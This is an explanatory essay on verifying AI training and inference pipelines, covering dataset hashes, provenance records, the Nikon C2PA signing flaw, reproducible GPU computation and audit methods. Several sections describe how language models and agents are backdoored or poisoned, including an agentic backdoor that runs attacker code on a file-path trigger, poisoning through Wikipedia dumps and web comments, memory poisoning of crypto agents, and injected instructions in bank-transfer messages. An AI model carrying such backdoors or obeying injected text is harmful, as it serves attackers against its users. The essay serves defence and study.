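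After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, began to publish SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, which was used for about three quarters of the downloads they observed. Three large datasets released after the warning, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no such hashes.

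Download scripts often ignore hashes even when they are published. Two older face datasets included hashes from the start or added them early, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them.

### Linking one stage to the next

An authentic dataset is no help if the company quietly trains on a different one. To rule this out, each stage of the pipeline has to start from exactly what the previous stage produced. Let c₀ be the hash of the raw data, c₁ the hash of the cleaned training set and c₂ the hash of the finished weights. The company then makes three claims:

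- The cleaning program turned the data with hash c₀ into the data with hash c₁.
- The training program turned the data with hash c₁ into the weights with hash c₂.
- The model with hash c₂ turned the query x into the answer y.

The verifier checks each claim and confirms that each one starts with the hash that ended the previous one. If the company trained on other data, the second claim would have to start with a different hash, and the verifier would see the mismatch.

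Balan and colleagues recommend a chain of separate proofs over one large proof of the whole pipeline. With a single proof, the company would have to prove the training again for every answer it gives. Separate proofs also let the company use the most efficient method for each stage.

Most links today are signed statements. Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft designed VAMP, a system in which every dataset, program and model has a signed manifest containing its hash. A manifest can point to the manifests of the things its object came from. For example, the manifest of a fine-tuned model (an existing model that has been trained further) points to the manifest of the original model. VAMP covers software because an attacker who can alter the training program doesn't need to alter the data.

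C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes much the same idea. C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an industry group best known for signed records that show where a photo came from and who edited it. The guidance extends these records to datasets and models. Most dataset formats have no room for such a record, so the publisher puts it in a separate file.

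The record of a model lists its ingredients, such as the training set, and the record of an answer can list the model and the prompt. If a developer saves intermediate versions during training, each version's record can list the previous one. C2PA also suggests separate hashes for the training, test and evaluation data, because an attacker can corrupt a model by changing how the data are divided or the order in which the model processes them.

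A signature on a model file lets the user confirm who released it and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't confirm that the developer trained the model on the dataset in the record, because a dishonest developer can sign a false record. C2PA allows the record to include an attestation of which software and hardware produced the model, which is stronger evidence. Without one, the verifier has to check the training itself. A signed link between the model and a dataset still commits the developer to that claim, so they can't later name a different dataset to an auditor.

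### Public logs

A publisher can also sign two different manifests and give them to different people. Each recipient finds a valid signature and matching hashes, so neither has reason to suspect that their datasets differ. An attacker who breaks into the publisher's systems can do the same.

The remedy is a *transparency log*, a public list where the operator can add entries but nobody can remove them unnoticed. Website certificates already go into such logs, and Carlini and colleagues propose the same for datasets, with the address, caption and hash of every picture. Users accept a manifest only if it is in the log. A publisher that gives different users different versions must therefore log them all, and anyone who compares the entries will notice the conflict. A log doesn't stop a bad manifest from going out, so it only works if somebody checks the entries.

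VAMP uses a similar ledger and gives publishers a receipt, so users can check that a manifest is in the ledger without contacting the ledger itself. Stokes and colleagues mention that the ledger also preserves the order of entries. A signature alone does not show when someone made it, because the signer can set their clock to any date. The order matters if, for instance, a developer claims to have finalized a test set before training began.

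A log entry can be a single hash, so private pipelines can use logs too. In a transparent pipeline, anyone who finds a suspicious entry can also download the data and see what changed.

### Where the chain still breaks

Balan and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025 and found no pipeline that was verifiable from the raw data to the final answer. They identified two main gaps.

The first gap lies between the raw data and the training set. Developers remove obscene or copyrighted pictures, often using another model, then unpack the remaining files, rescale the values and turn them into arrays of numbers. A camera's signature covers the original photo but not the array. Cryptographers have written proofs for a few of these steps, such as filtering and sorting tables, but most of the others have none.

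This gap is much easier to close for open data. The developer can publish the raw files and the cleaning program, and a verifier can run the program and compare the hashes. This may take considerable compute if the filter is itself a large model, but it requires no new cryptography. Similarly, if the owner of a cropped photo is willing to show the original, the verifier can check the camera's signature and repeat the crop. The usual alternative is to trust the editing software's signature on the new version.

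The second gap lies between training and use. A proof of training shows that somebody trained a certain model correctly, and a proof of inference shows that some model gave a certain answer, but the user also needs to know that it was the same model. Users can compare hashes of the weights, but the same model can have two different hashes even when everyone is honest. This happens because proof systems often round the weights to fit whole-number arithmetic, and the two systems may round differently.

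Balan and colleagues name one system, ZKAudit, whose proofs of training and inference fit together directly. With other systems, a developer who hides the weights must also prove that the versions used in the two proofs came from the same original. If the developer publishes the weights, they can also publish the rounding program so that anyone can repeat the conversion.

The same gap affects people who ask a company to delete their data. Balan and colleagues discuss a system by Eisenhofer and others that can prove a company removed a record and updated its model accordingly. The system cannot prove that the company then replaced the old model on its servers, so the person's data may still influence the answers customers receive.

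## What an authentic source does not guarantee

A company can trace every record in its training set to a named source and still end up with a bad model. Premise 3 requires that the source be reliable for the purpose and that attackers cannot easily write into it, and neither a signature nor an oracle can establish that. Authentic data can be false, malicious or incomplete. A dishonest trainer can also produce a bad model from good data by choosing the order in which the model trains on it.

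### A real camera and a picture of nothing

Some cameras sign each photo as they take it, using the C2PA format. Nikon (2025) added this feature to its Z6 III in a firmware update on 27 August 2025, under the name Nikon Authenticity Service. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack found that he could make the camera sign pictures it had not taken.

The flaw lay in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. Horshack first used it to get a valid signature on a photo from a camera that had no certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he then generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, encoded it in Nikon's raw file format and grafted it onto a file from a second, uncertified Z6 III. He then took a multiple exposure with his certified camera, which signed the generated picture.

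The signed file was authentic, since it came from a Nikon camera and nobody had altered it afterward. Nobody had stolen a key or forged a signature. But people also took the signature to mean that the camera had photographed a real scene, which was false.

Nikon suspended the service and told its users in September that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. But a camera could keep signing pictures until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud, and the programs that verify C2PA signatures did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced them to check, they correctly rejected his pictures.

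In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues date the actual revocation to November 2025. In their tests, Adobe's checking tool still accepted a signed AI image from the camera and another tool rejected it, but neither mentioned the revocation. Nikon Rumors reported in August 2026 that Nikon had still not restored the service (*Nikon Image Space is no more*).

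Secrecy would not have stopped Horshack, and a concern for privacy made the cleanup harder. C2PA allows only one way to check whether a certificate has been revoked, which is to ask an online service about it. Because this tells the service which certificate somebody is looking at, C2PA made the check optional. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer published lists of revoked certificates, which a program can download whole without revealing which entry it needs.

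Better firmware can fix this flaw, but it can't guarantee that what the camera photographs is genuine. As Allen and colleagues point out, anyone can show an AI-generated image on a good monitor and photograph it with a certified camera. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat screen. That makes the trick harder, though a staged scene with actors would presumably pass.

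Researchers at Microsoft, which helped to found C2PA, write in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true" and that people have to decide how far they trust the signer. They also think that a camera that works offline needs secure hardware before its signatures deserve much confidence.

Authenticated data from a website can be false, just as an authenticated photo can be misleading. ISW's own server delivered the map with the fake Russian advance. For both websites and cameras, the best protection is a second source that does not depend on the first, such as another photographer at the same event.

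### Poison in a genuine snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly. But developers who train on Wikipedia generally download a dump instead of reading the live site. A dump is an official copy of all the articles, made by Wikipedia's operators on a published schedule.

Carlini and colleagues noticed that a malicious Wikipedia edit only has to last until the program that creates Wikipedia's data dump copies the page. The program works through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach the target article and make the edit just before. A volunteer may undo the edit minutes later, but it stays in the dump. Every hash will match, because the poisoned text is exactly what Wikipedia published.

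Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Those tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open training set.

The operators could stop the attacker from timing his edit by copying the articles in a random order and keeping that order secret until the copy is finished. They could also leave out recent edits until volunteers have had time to check them. Both remedies allow the dataset to be fully public. Encrypting the dump would not help, because the attacker edits a public page before anyone copies it.

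An attacker may need far less than 0.27% of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an unrealistic amount of text.

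A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, so the largest model had more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

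Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, continued with the trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

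The researchers also taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned two chat models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. In the fine-tuning experiments, it made little difference whether the researchers mixed in 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

The study has important limits. Gibberish is easy to learn, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with today's leading models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

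A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and did include post-training. They built agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website whenever it encountered a file path containing "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on the victim's machine, so the attacker would not have to plant the trigger. Most of the effective poison was ordinary-looking prose, such as notes on a software change, that stated the rule as a fact.

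When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. The middle model did so for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on capability tests and almost never misbehaved without the trigger, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the poisoning.

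This was not a replication, since a share of 0.1% here means 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. The largest model still sometimes responded to the trigger at a share of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the number in the 250 documents. But all three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of documents an attacker needs stays constant as the training set grows.

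The amount of data an attacker must corrupt to make a model worse in general probably does grow with the size of the training set. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and found that the model's loss on clean text grew roughly as Cε^a, where C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. A backdoor needs less poisoned data because the model only has to learn one rare association.

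### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia is a small part of most training sets. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines comment sections, which let an attacker write on thousands of websites he does not own. Without posting anything on real sites, the researchers took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced the existing comments with poisoned text and ran the pages through the filters of an open training set.

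Of the pages examined, 3.4% had comments. The text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. To place 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with a program that posts automatically.

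Graf and colleagues then trained models on text that praised one company over a rival. At a poison share of 0.1%, their largest model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points, and larger models generally lost more of the effect than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for their backdoor. This may be because clean fine-tuning includes many ordinary questions and answers, which can correct a general bias, but rarely includes the trigger.

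Secrecy is easier to justify here. The developers of open training sets publish their sources and filters, so an attacker can privately test comments against the filters and rewrite them until they get through. Graf and colleagues raise this concern but say that nobody has yet measured how much this information helps attackers. They certainly don't need it, because the attackers in both backdoor studies knew nothing about the filters or the training program. Hiding a training set also hinders defenders, because when someone discovers a trigger, only the developer can search a closed dataset for it, whereas anyone can search an open one.

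### Records that are missing

An oracle can show that a document is genuine, but not that the person has provided every relevant document. Allen and colleagues mention that a patient can use an oracle to share only part of her health record. This protects her privacy, but a model given only the records from her healthy years will probably assess her inaccurately. Bob could likewise give the lender statements from his savings account and leave out those from his overdrawn account.

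A lender can sometimes detect a missing statement from the others. The closing balance in August should equal the opening balance in September, so Bob can't drop a bad month without the lender noticing. But the statements don't show whether he has an account at another bank, so the lender needs another source, such as a credit bureau, to check. Similarly, a Merkle root cannot show that the dataset contains everything the source had.

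Programs can lose records too. The operator of a machine with a TEE can interrupt a program and restart it from an older saved state, erasing everything the program has stored since. Allen and colleagues describe this *rollback* as a danger for AI agents, which keep notes between tasks. The attestation still identifies the right program, and the old notes are genuine. ROTE and Narrator counter the attack by having TEEs on several machines keep a shared count of updates, so that an old state has the wrong count. Designers can also use a blockchain to keep track, but they often connect it incorrectly.

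Confidentiality can help with missing records. A patient who leaves out a psychiatric diagnosis because she doesn't want the company's staff to read it may include it if only a sealed program will process it. Confidentiality does not help with people like Bob, who leave out records to get a better decision.

### The order of the data

A verifier might check that every record is genuine, complete and harmless, and still receive a sabotaged model, because the result of training depends on which minibatch comes first.

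A model with a single weight is enough to show this. Suppose θ starts at 0.5 and each record moves it a tenth of the way towards the right answer y:

θ ← θ − 0.1(θ − y)

The dataset has ten records with y = 0 and ten with y = 1, so the best estimate is 0.5. θ ends at about 0.71 if the trainer presents all the zeros first, and at about 0.29 if he presents the ones first. Both runs use the same records and program, but the results differ because later records affect θ more.

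In a larger model the effect of swapping two minibatches A and B is smaller, but it does not vanish. Let g_A and g_B be their gradients at the starting weights, and let H_B be the matrix that describes how B's gradient changes as the weights move. After a step on A and then a step on B, the weights are approximately

θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

In the opposite order, the last term is η²H_A g_B. The step size η is small, so one swap has little effect. But training takes many thousands of steps, and someone who controls the order can make the small differences add up in the direction they want.

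*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) describes an attack that changes the order in which a model receives its training records, but not the records themselves or the model's design. The attacker trains a second model alongside the first to estimate which records the first predicts poorly, then uses those estimates to order the data. A single pass through the data in the attacker's order could slow training or undo all the progress so far.

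An attacker can also plant a backdoor using only clean records, by choosing which ones the model trains on together. The attacker first calculates the gradient that a batch of poisoned records would produce. They then search the clean data for records whose combined gradient is as close to it as possible, and train the model on those records in one batch. The weights move roughly as they would have on the poisoned batch.

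The claim that the trainer has to prove, θ = Train(D, h, r), therefore has to include the order of the data. Trainers normally shuffle the data with a random number generator, so publishing the shuffling program and its seed is enough to let anyone reproduce the order. A dishonest trainer might still try many seeds and keep the one that suits him best. To prevent this, the trainer can commit to the dataset and then take the seed from a later public event that he can't influence, such as a lottery draw.

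The attacker in this case is whoever feeds data to the model, so keeping the data order secret would protect only the attacker. Publishing a seed takes almost no effort and reveals nothing about the people in the dataset.

### Backdoors that nobody can find in the weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights may still need to prove how he trained it. Research on undetectable backdoors shows that in some cases even very good experts cannot find a backdoor by inspecting the finished model.

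*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) first considers users who can only send queries to a model. It proves that a malicious trainer can give the model a backdoor that no efficient test by these users will find, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all cryptography relies on them. The trainer builds a signature checker into the model, which changes its answer when the fine details of an input contain a valid signature. Nobody can make such an input without the trainer's private key.

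Publishing the weights helps against this construction, because someone who reads them may notice the signature checker. But Goldwasser and colleagues also gave two constructions for models with published weights. Both apply only to networks with one hidden layer, and their security assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in one of the two constructions, someone without the backdoor can find stronger attacks than the trainer can with it.

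Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for deeper networks. Their first layer multiplies an input x, a list of n whole numbers, by a random matrix A and produces a much shorter list of m numbers. An honest trainer draws the entries of A independently from a bell curve and never changes them. A dishonest trainer generates A together with a secret list z, so that Az is almost zero. For any input x, it follows that

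A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

A network's first layer can map two inputs that look quite different to nearly identical outputs, so the rest of the network processes them alike. In one demonstration, a network rated a picture of a boot and a visibly altered copy as much more similar than two ordinary pictures of boots. An attacker could use this to get a forbidden input past a filter.

Even with unlimited computing power, an inspector could do little better than chance at telling honest weights from dishonest ones. The two distributions differ by at most about √(m/n), up to slowly growing factors. For a layer that reduces n = 10,000 numbers to m = 100, that is 0.1, so an inspector who sees one model would guess right at most about 55% of the time. Finding a suitable z by brute force would not prove dishonesty, because honest matrices have them too. The dishonest trainer already knows such a z,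 but finding one is infeasible for anyone else under the assumptions behind much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers.

The theorem needs three conditions:

- Training leaves the random first layer unchanged.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

The theorem shows that no inspection method is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every network. But most large language models do not meet the first condition, since training adjusts all their layers, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone could plant this particular backdoor in a commercial chatbot.

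The dishonest trainer uses the same data and the same updates as an honest one, and differs only in how he generates the first layer. A verifier who takes that layer as given and repeats the rest of the training will get exactly the published weights and approve the model. The verifier should therefore require the trainer to derive the layer from a short public seed with a standard generator. The trainer could then no longer build the layer's matrix around a z of his choice, and trying seeds until one happened to fit should be hopeless.

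If the developer hid the weights, users could only query the model, and the trainer could use the simpler backdoor with the signature checker. Secrecy makes this problem worse unless it comes with a proof that the training, including its random choices, was done correctly.

### What authentication does prevent

Authentication still rules out many attacks, such as the forged bank statement with hidden text. Researchers have spent years looking for a general defence against *adversarial* inputs, which are designed to fool a model. According to Allen and colleagues, most proposed defences fail as soon as an attacker adapts to them. Training a model on adversarial inputs works best so far, but it takes a lot of computation and protects poorly against new kinds of attack.

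An authenticated pipeline restricts what an attacker can send. If Bob submits a PDF of his bank statement, he can choose every character on the page, including invisible ones. If the statement has to come from his bank through an oracle, he can change it only by making real transactions, so to show a balance of $100,000 he needs to get $100,000 into the account.

Bob can still influence what an authentic bank statement contains. Many banks print payers' messages on statements, so he could send himself a dollar with a message that contains an instruction to the lender's model. The lender can prevent this by passing only dates and amounts to the model. If the model is published, Bob could also test transaction histories on it until he finds one that would get him approved. Keeping the model secret would make this harder, but even with a published model he would have to carry out those transactions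 with real money.

It is hard to say how much safer this makes the lender. Allen and colleagues call the benefit an intuition that still needs evidence, and leave open what a good measure would be and how to assess it. Any measure would have to fit the particular source. For Bob, it would depend on which transactions the bank allows and how it reports them. Most research on adversarial inputs lets the attacker change the input without regard to such rules. One possible measure is the least money Bob needs to turn a rejection into an approval, compared with the size of the loan.

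The benefit mostly disappears when the attacker can write freely inside the trusted source. A social media site may deliver every post with a perfect proof of origin, but the proof only shows which site the post came from, and almost anyone, including the attacker, can post there. The same is true of comments under a newspaper article, even if the newspaper is careful. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately, which amounts to treating the article and the comments as two sources.

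AI agents face this problem continually because they save what they read. Allen and colleagues describe attacks on ElizaOS, a system for agents that manage cryptocurrency. The attacker plants false information in an agent's memory, which can lead the agent to make unauthorised payments when it later retrieves that information. A TEE can stop the machine's operator from editing the memory, and an oracle can keep out pages that falsely appear to come from a trusted site, but neither can detect a malicious post on the real site. Encrypting the memory wouldn't help, since the agent itself saves the post there and can read everything it contains.

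Private pipelines can make poisoning harder to spot. In federated learning, for instance, participants train on their own data and send only model updates. If the system hides those updates too, nobody can inspect them individually. With open data, a reviewer can at least read a suspicious post and find out who wrote it.

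## Checking an open computation by running it again

Premise 4 holds if the verifier can check the computation at an acceptable cost. When a program and its inputs are open, anyone can check the result by running the program again. Public blockchains work this way, with many computers running each transaction and agreeing on the outcome. Allen and colleagues note that blockchains do not keep anything confidential by default. Re-execution needs no special hardware or new cryptography. But honest computers often get slightly different results from the same program, and repeating a large training run costs about as much as the original.

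### Why honest machines disagree

Neural networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. For example, the common 32-bit format holds about seven significant digits. A computer that uses this format to add 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 in that order gets 1. If it adds 100,000,000 and 1 first, it rounds the result back to 100,000,000, and adding −100,000,000 then gives 0.

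More ordinary numbers cause the same problem. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, add 10.02, 0.2 and a number close to 13.1628, and round the sum to 16 bits. Changing the order of addition can change the result from 23.375 to about 23.391.

On a graphics processor (GPU), this order depends on the chip, the software version and how many other customers' requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large language model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, although it always chose the most likely next token. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding error determines which one the model chooses, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

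Differences also build up in training, because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. Srivastava and colleagues trained models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same data order, random seed and software. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU matched exactly, but runs on different types produced different models. A verifier who used a different type of GPU from the trainer and compared only the hashes of the weights would wrongly accuse an honest trainer of fraud.

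### Forcing identical results

The easiest remedy is to specify which hardware and software must be used, as EigenAI did in its tests. Karvonen and colleagues report that suitable software then gives identical results however busy the server is, so the verifier can require an exact match. But anyone checking the result needs the same type of GPU.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, avoid that restriction with RepOps, a software library that adds numbers in the same order on every GPU. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a sum of products:

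C_ij = A_i1 B_1j + A_i2 B_2j + … + A_iK B_Kj

RepOps lets the GPU compute different entries in parallel, since they don't affect each other, but adds up the products within each entry one by one. Any chip that follows the standard rounding rules then gets the same result to the last bit.

RepOps made inference take 58% longer and training 67% longer for a Llama model with one billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre GPU. On the smaller T4, the increases were 218% and 374%. These figures compare RepOps with ordinary software in the same 32-bit format. Companies usually run large models in shorter, faster formats, so switching to RepOps would probably slow them down more than these figures show. RepOps supports only the 32-bit format, because fewer chips follow the standard for shorter ones. It also guarantees identical results only for programs that run on a single GPU, and large models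 need many.

Srivastava and colleagues use another method for training, in which the trainer computes in a 64-bit format and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. This usually removes the differences between GPUs. Occasionally a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and one GPU rounds it up while another rounds it down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor follows the log in these close cases.

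With the log, all three types of GPU produced identical models when the researchers trained the image classifier ResNet-50 from scratch and when they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The size of the log is a bigger problem. For GPT-2, the log took about 20 megabytes per 512-token step, or about 40 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a training run on a trillion tokens would need 40 petabytes of storage, even for this small model. Nearly all of the log is unnecessary. In the ResNet-50 experiment, the trainer logged about 456 million rounding choices per step and the auditor needed about 25 of them, but nobody yet knows how to predict which ones the auditor will need.

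The log also gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom. If he knows which GPU the auditor will use, he can find the n values where the auditor would accept either rounding, and choose the model he prefers from the 2ⁿ possibilities. Srivastava and colleagues argue that he could not plant a backdoor of his choice this way, because all these models come from the agreed data and settings. They also found that rounding differences change a model much less than reshuffling its data does. That is only partly reassuring, because a carefully chosen data order can do far more damage than a random shuffle, and carefully chosen roundings may likewise do far more damage than ordinary rounding differences.

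### Accepting small differences

A verifier can also allow the results to differ and decide how large a difference to accept. This check is especially fast for language models, because a model has to write its answer one token at a time, while a verifier who already has the answer can process all the tokens at once. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a model trained partly on strangers' computers, the check can be up to 100 times faster than writing the text.

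That project used the method from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer, which rounding errors affect least, and compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The verifier recomputes the numbers and checks them against the fingerprint. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 have the wrong order of magnitude, or if the finer digits differ too much on average. In honest runs on different GPUs and with different software, at most 28 had the wrong order of magnitude. When the researchers secretly added instructions to the prompt, at least 67 did. Their tests, which also covered swapped models and reduced precision, produced no false alarms and missed no cheating.

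A provider can still pass this check dishonestly by generating the answer with a cheaper model, then running the advertised model once over the finished text. That single run is quick and produces valid fingerprints. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap and also expect problems with small prompt changes, light fine-tuning and 8-bit arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues close the gap by checking how the provider chose each token. Language models normally choose partly at random, so the provider and the verifier first agree on a random seed. For each possible token i, the model computes a score ℓ_i. The software then adds random noise g_i, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature:

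z_i = ℓ_i + T g_i

The provider has to output the token with the highest z. The verifier uses the same seed, so it gets the same noise. In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched. When a token does not match, the verifier measures how far that token's z falls below the highest z, and averages these shortfalls over many tokens.

After 300 tokens, this average almost perfectly separated the original model from a cheaper version with its weights compressed to four bits. The provider doesn't have to compute or store anything extra. Subtler changes are harder to detect. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues struggled to detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the verifier might be using a different GPU from the provider.

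These checks can catch honest mistakes too. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the company's models from choosing the most likely tokens, and Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate limit for each operation in the network, such as a single matrix multiplication. It uses two kinds of limit. One is derived from the rounding rules and covers the worst case. The other comes from measurements on several types of GPU, and for language models it is 100 to 1,000 times tighter. The checks slowed a model with eight billion parameters by 0.3%.

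The researchers then attacked their own system by altering the intermediate results as far as the limits allowed, to try to change the final answer. Up to 2.4% of the attacks on this model succeeded against the mathematical limits. None succeeded against the measured limits, even when the researchers made them three times looser, and the measured limits did not reject any honest results. But an attack the researchers did not try may still succeed.

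Tolerance is also risky when a lot depends on one token. If a model that settles a prediction market gives "Yes" and "No" almost equal probability, both answers can pass the check, and the operator can pick the one that pays him. Requiring identical results would be better here, since even a fivefold slowdown hardly matters for a program that reads one headline. The operator could also announce in advance that a near tie counts as undecided.

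### Settling a dispute without repeating everything

A trader who reruns the model may discover that the operator's answer is wrong, but he still has to convince whoever holds the money. The holder may be a program on a blockchain, which cannot run a language model. *Bisection* lets a referee with so little computing power settle the dispute.

Suppose the computation has 2²⁰ steps, or 1,048,576. The operator and the trader have both run it, and each can supply a hash of the computer's state after any step. They agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one. The referee asks both for the hash after step 524,288, the halfway point. If the hashes match, the referee continues with the second half, and otherwise with the first. Each round halves the part in dispute, so after 20 rounds only one step is left. Both sides accept the state before that step and disagree about the state after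 it. The referee repeats this step and sees who is wrong. A thousand times as many steps would take ten more rounds.

Arun and colleagues credit the idea to the cryptographers Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, and adapt it to neural networks, whose states can fill many gigabytes. Their referee first looks for the disputed training step. To save time, the two sides exchange hashes of several saved states in each round, not just the middle one. With 20 states per round, each side has to rerun less than 6% of the training during the dispute. With 100 states, each side reruns about 1%, but the storage needed for the states of a model with eight billion parameters rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

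The referee then looks for the disputed operation within that step. Sometimes it doesn't need to compute anything. For example, if the two sides disagree about the model's structure, it can check the published specification. At most, it has to repeat one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

This search requires identical results. If honest computers' results differ slightly, nearly all the hashes differ and the search leads to a harmless rounding error. Yao and colleagues therefore compare the numbers instead of their hashes. The operator divides the computation into pieces, and the challenger names the first piece whose output exceeds the measured limits. They repeat this process within that piece until they reach a single operation. The referee tests the operation's output against the mathematical limit. If that test is inconclusive, a small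 committee votes on whether the output exceeds the measured limit. The vote is reliable only if most of the committee is honest.

These checks work only if somebody can rerun the computation, so challengers need the inputs and the model. Yao and colleagues designed their system for models with public weights. Any trader with enough computing power can check a transparent pipeline, but if the operator publishes only a hash of the weights, outsiders cannot challenge the operator unless the model's owner gives them access.

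In the system of Arun and colleagues, the customer hires several providers to do the same job and gets the right answer if at least one is honest. If all of them cheat, the referee will accept a wrong answer. Hiring two providers at least doubles the cost, but Arun and colleagues put the total overhead below a factor of ten even with RepOps, compared with at least 10,000 for cryptographic proofs.

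Volunteers have little reason to keep checking an operator who never cheats, because they pay for the computation and never find any cheating. The INTELLECT-2 project's own validators can check a random sample of the work. Contributors don't know which batches the validators will check, and they are rewarded for valid work and penalized for invalid work.

Challengers also need time, so under Yao and colleagues' rules an answer becomes final only if nobody challenges it within a fixed period. A prediction market can easily delay its payouts by a day, but a doctor with a patient in the room can't wait that long, and penalizing the provider afterwards will not undo a wrong treatment.

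### Replaying part of a training run

Few organisations could afford to repeat the training of a large model just to check it. A trainer can make partial checks possible by saving *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights and everything else needed to resume training. The verifier loads a checkpoint, replays the steps up to the next one and compares the results. The verifier must choose the steps at random, after the trainer has committed to the checkpoints. Otherwise the trainer could cheat on steps they expect to go unchecked.

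If the verifier replays each step with probability p, and the trainer has falsified k steps, the chance of catching him is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the verifier replays 1% of the steps, it has about a 95% chance of catching a trainer who falsified 300 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching one who falsified a single step. Sampling therefore works well against a trainer who skips a tenth of the work to save money, but badly against one who needs only one malicious update. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would fit into one large minibatch, although it is not clear that their attack would work in a single step.

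Openness makes sampling stronger because the checks of independent verifiers add up. If 300 people each replay a random 1% of the steps, they have a 95% chance of catching a single false step. With a closed model, only auditors the trainer admits can contribute. But publishing checkpoints takes a lot of storage. A 32-bit checkpoint of a model with eight billion parameters takes up about 96 gigabytes, because the common Adam training method stores two extra numbers for every weight.

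### How forgers beat proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-learning*, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, was an early system of this kind. The trainer saves checkpoints and a record of the data used. As Arun and colleagues describe it, the verifier replays the segments in which the weights changed most, on the assumption that honest training changes them only a little at a time. The verifier accepts a segment if the replayed weights are close enough to the recorded ones.

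A forger who knows this rule can keep the false steps small so that the verifier replays other segments. The verifier also has to allow for rounding differences between GPUs, and a forged step can pass if its error falls within the same margin. Srivastava and colleagues cite several papers in which researchers forged such proofs.

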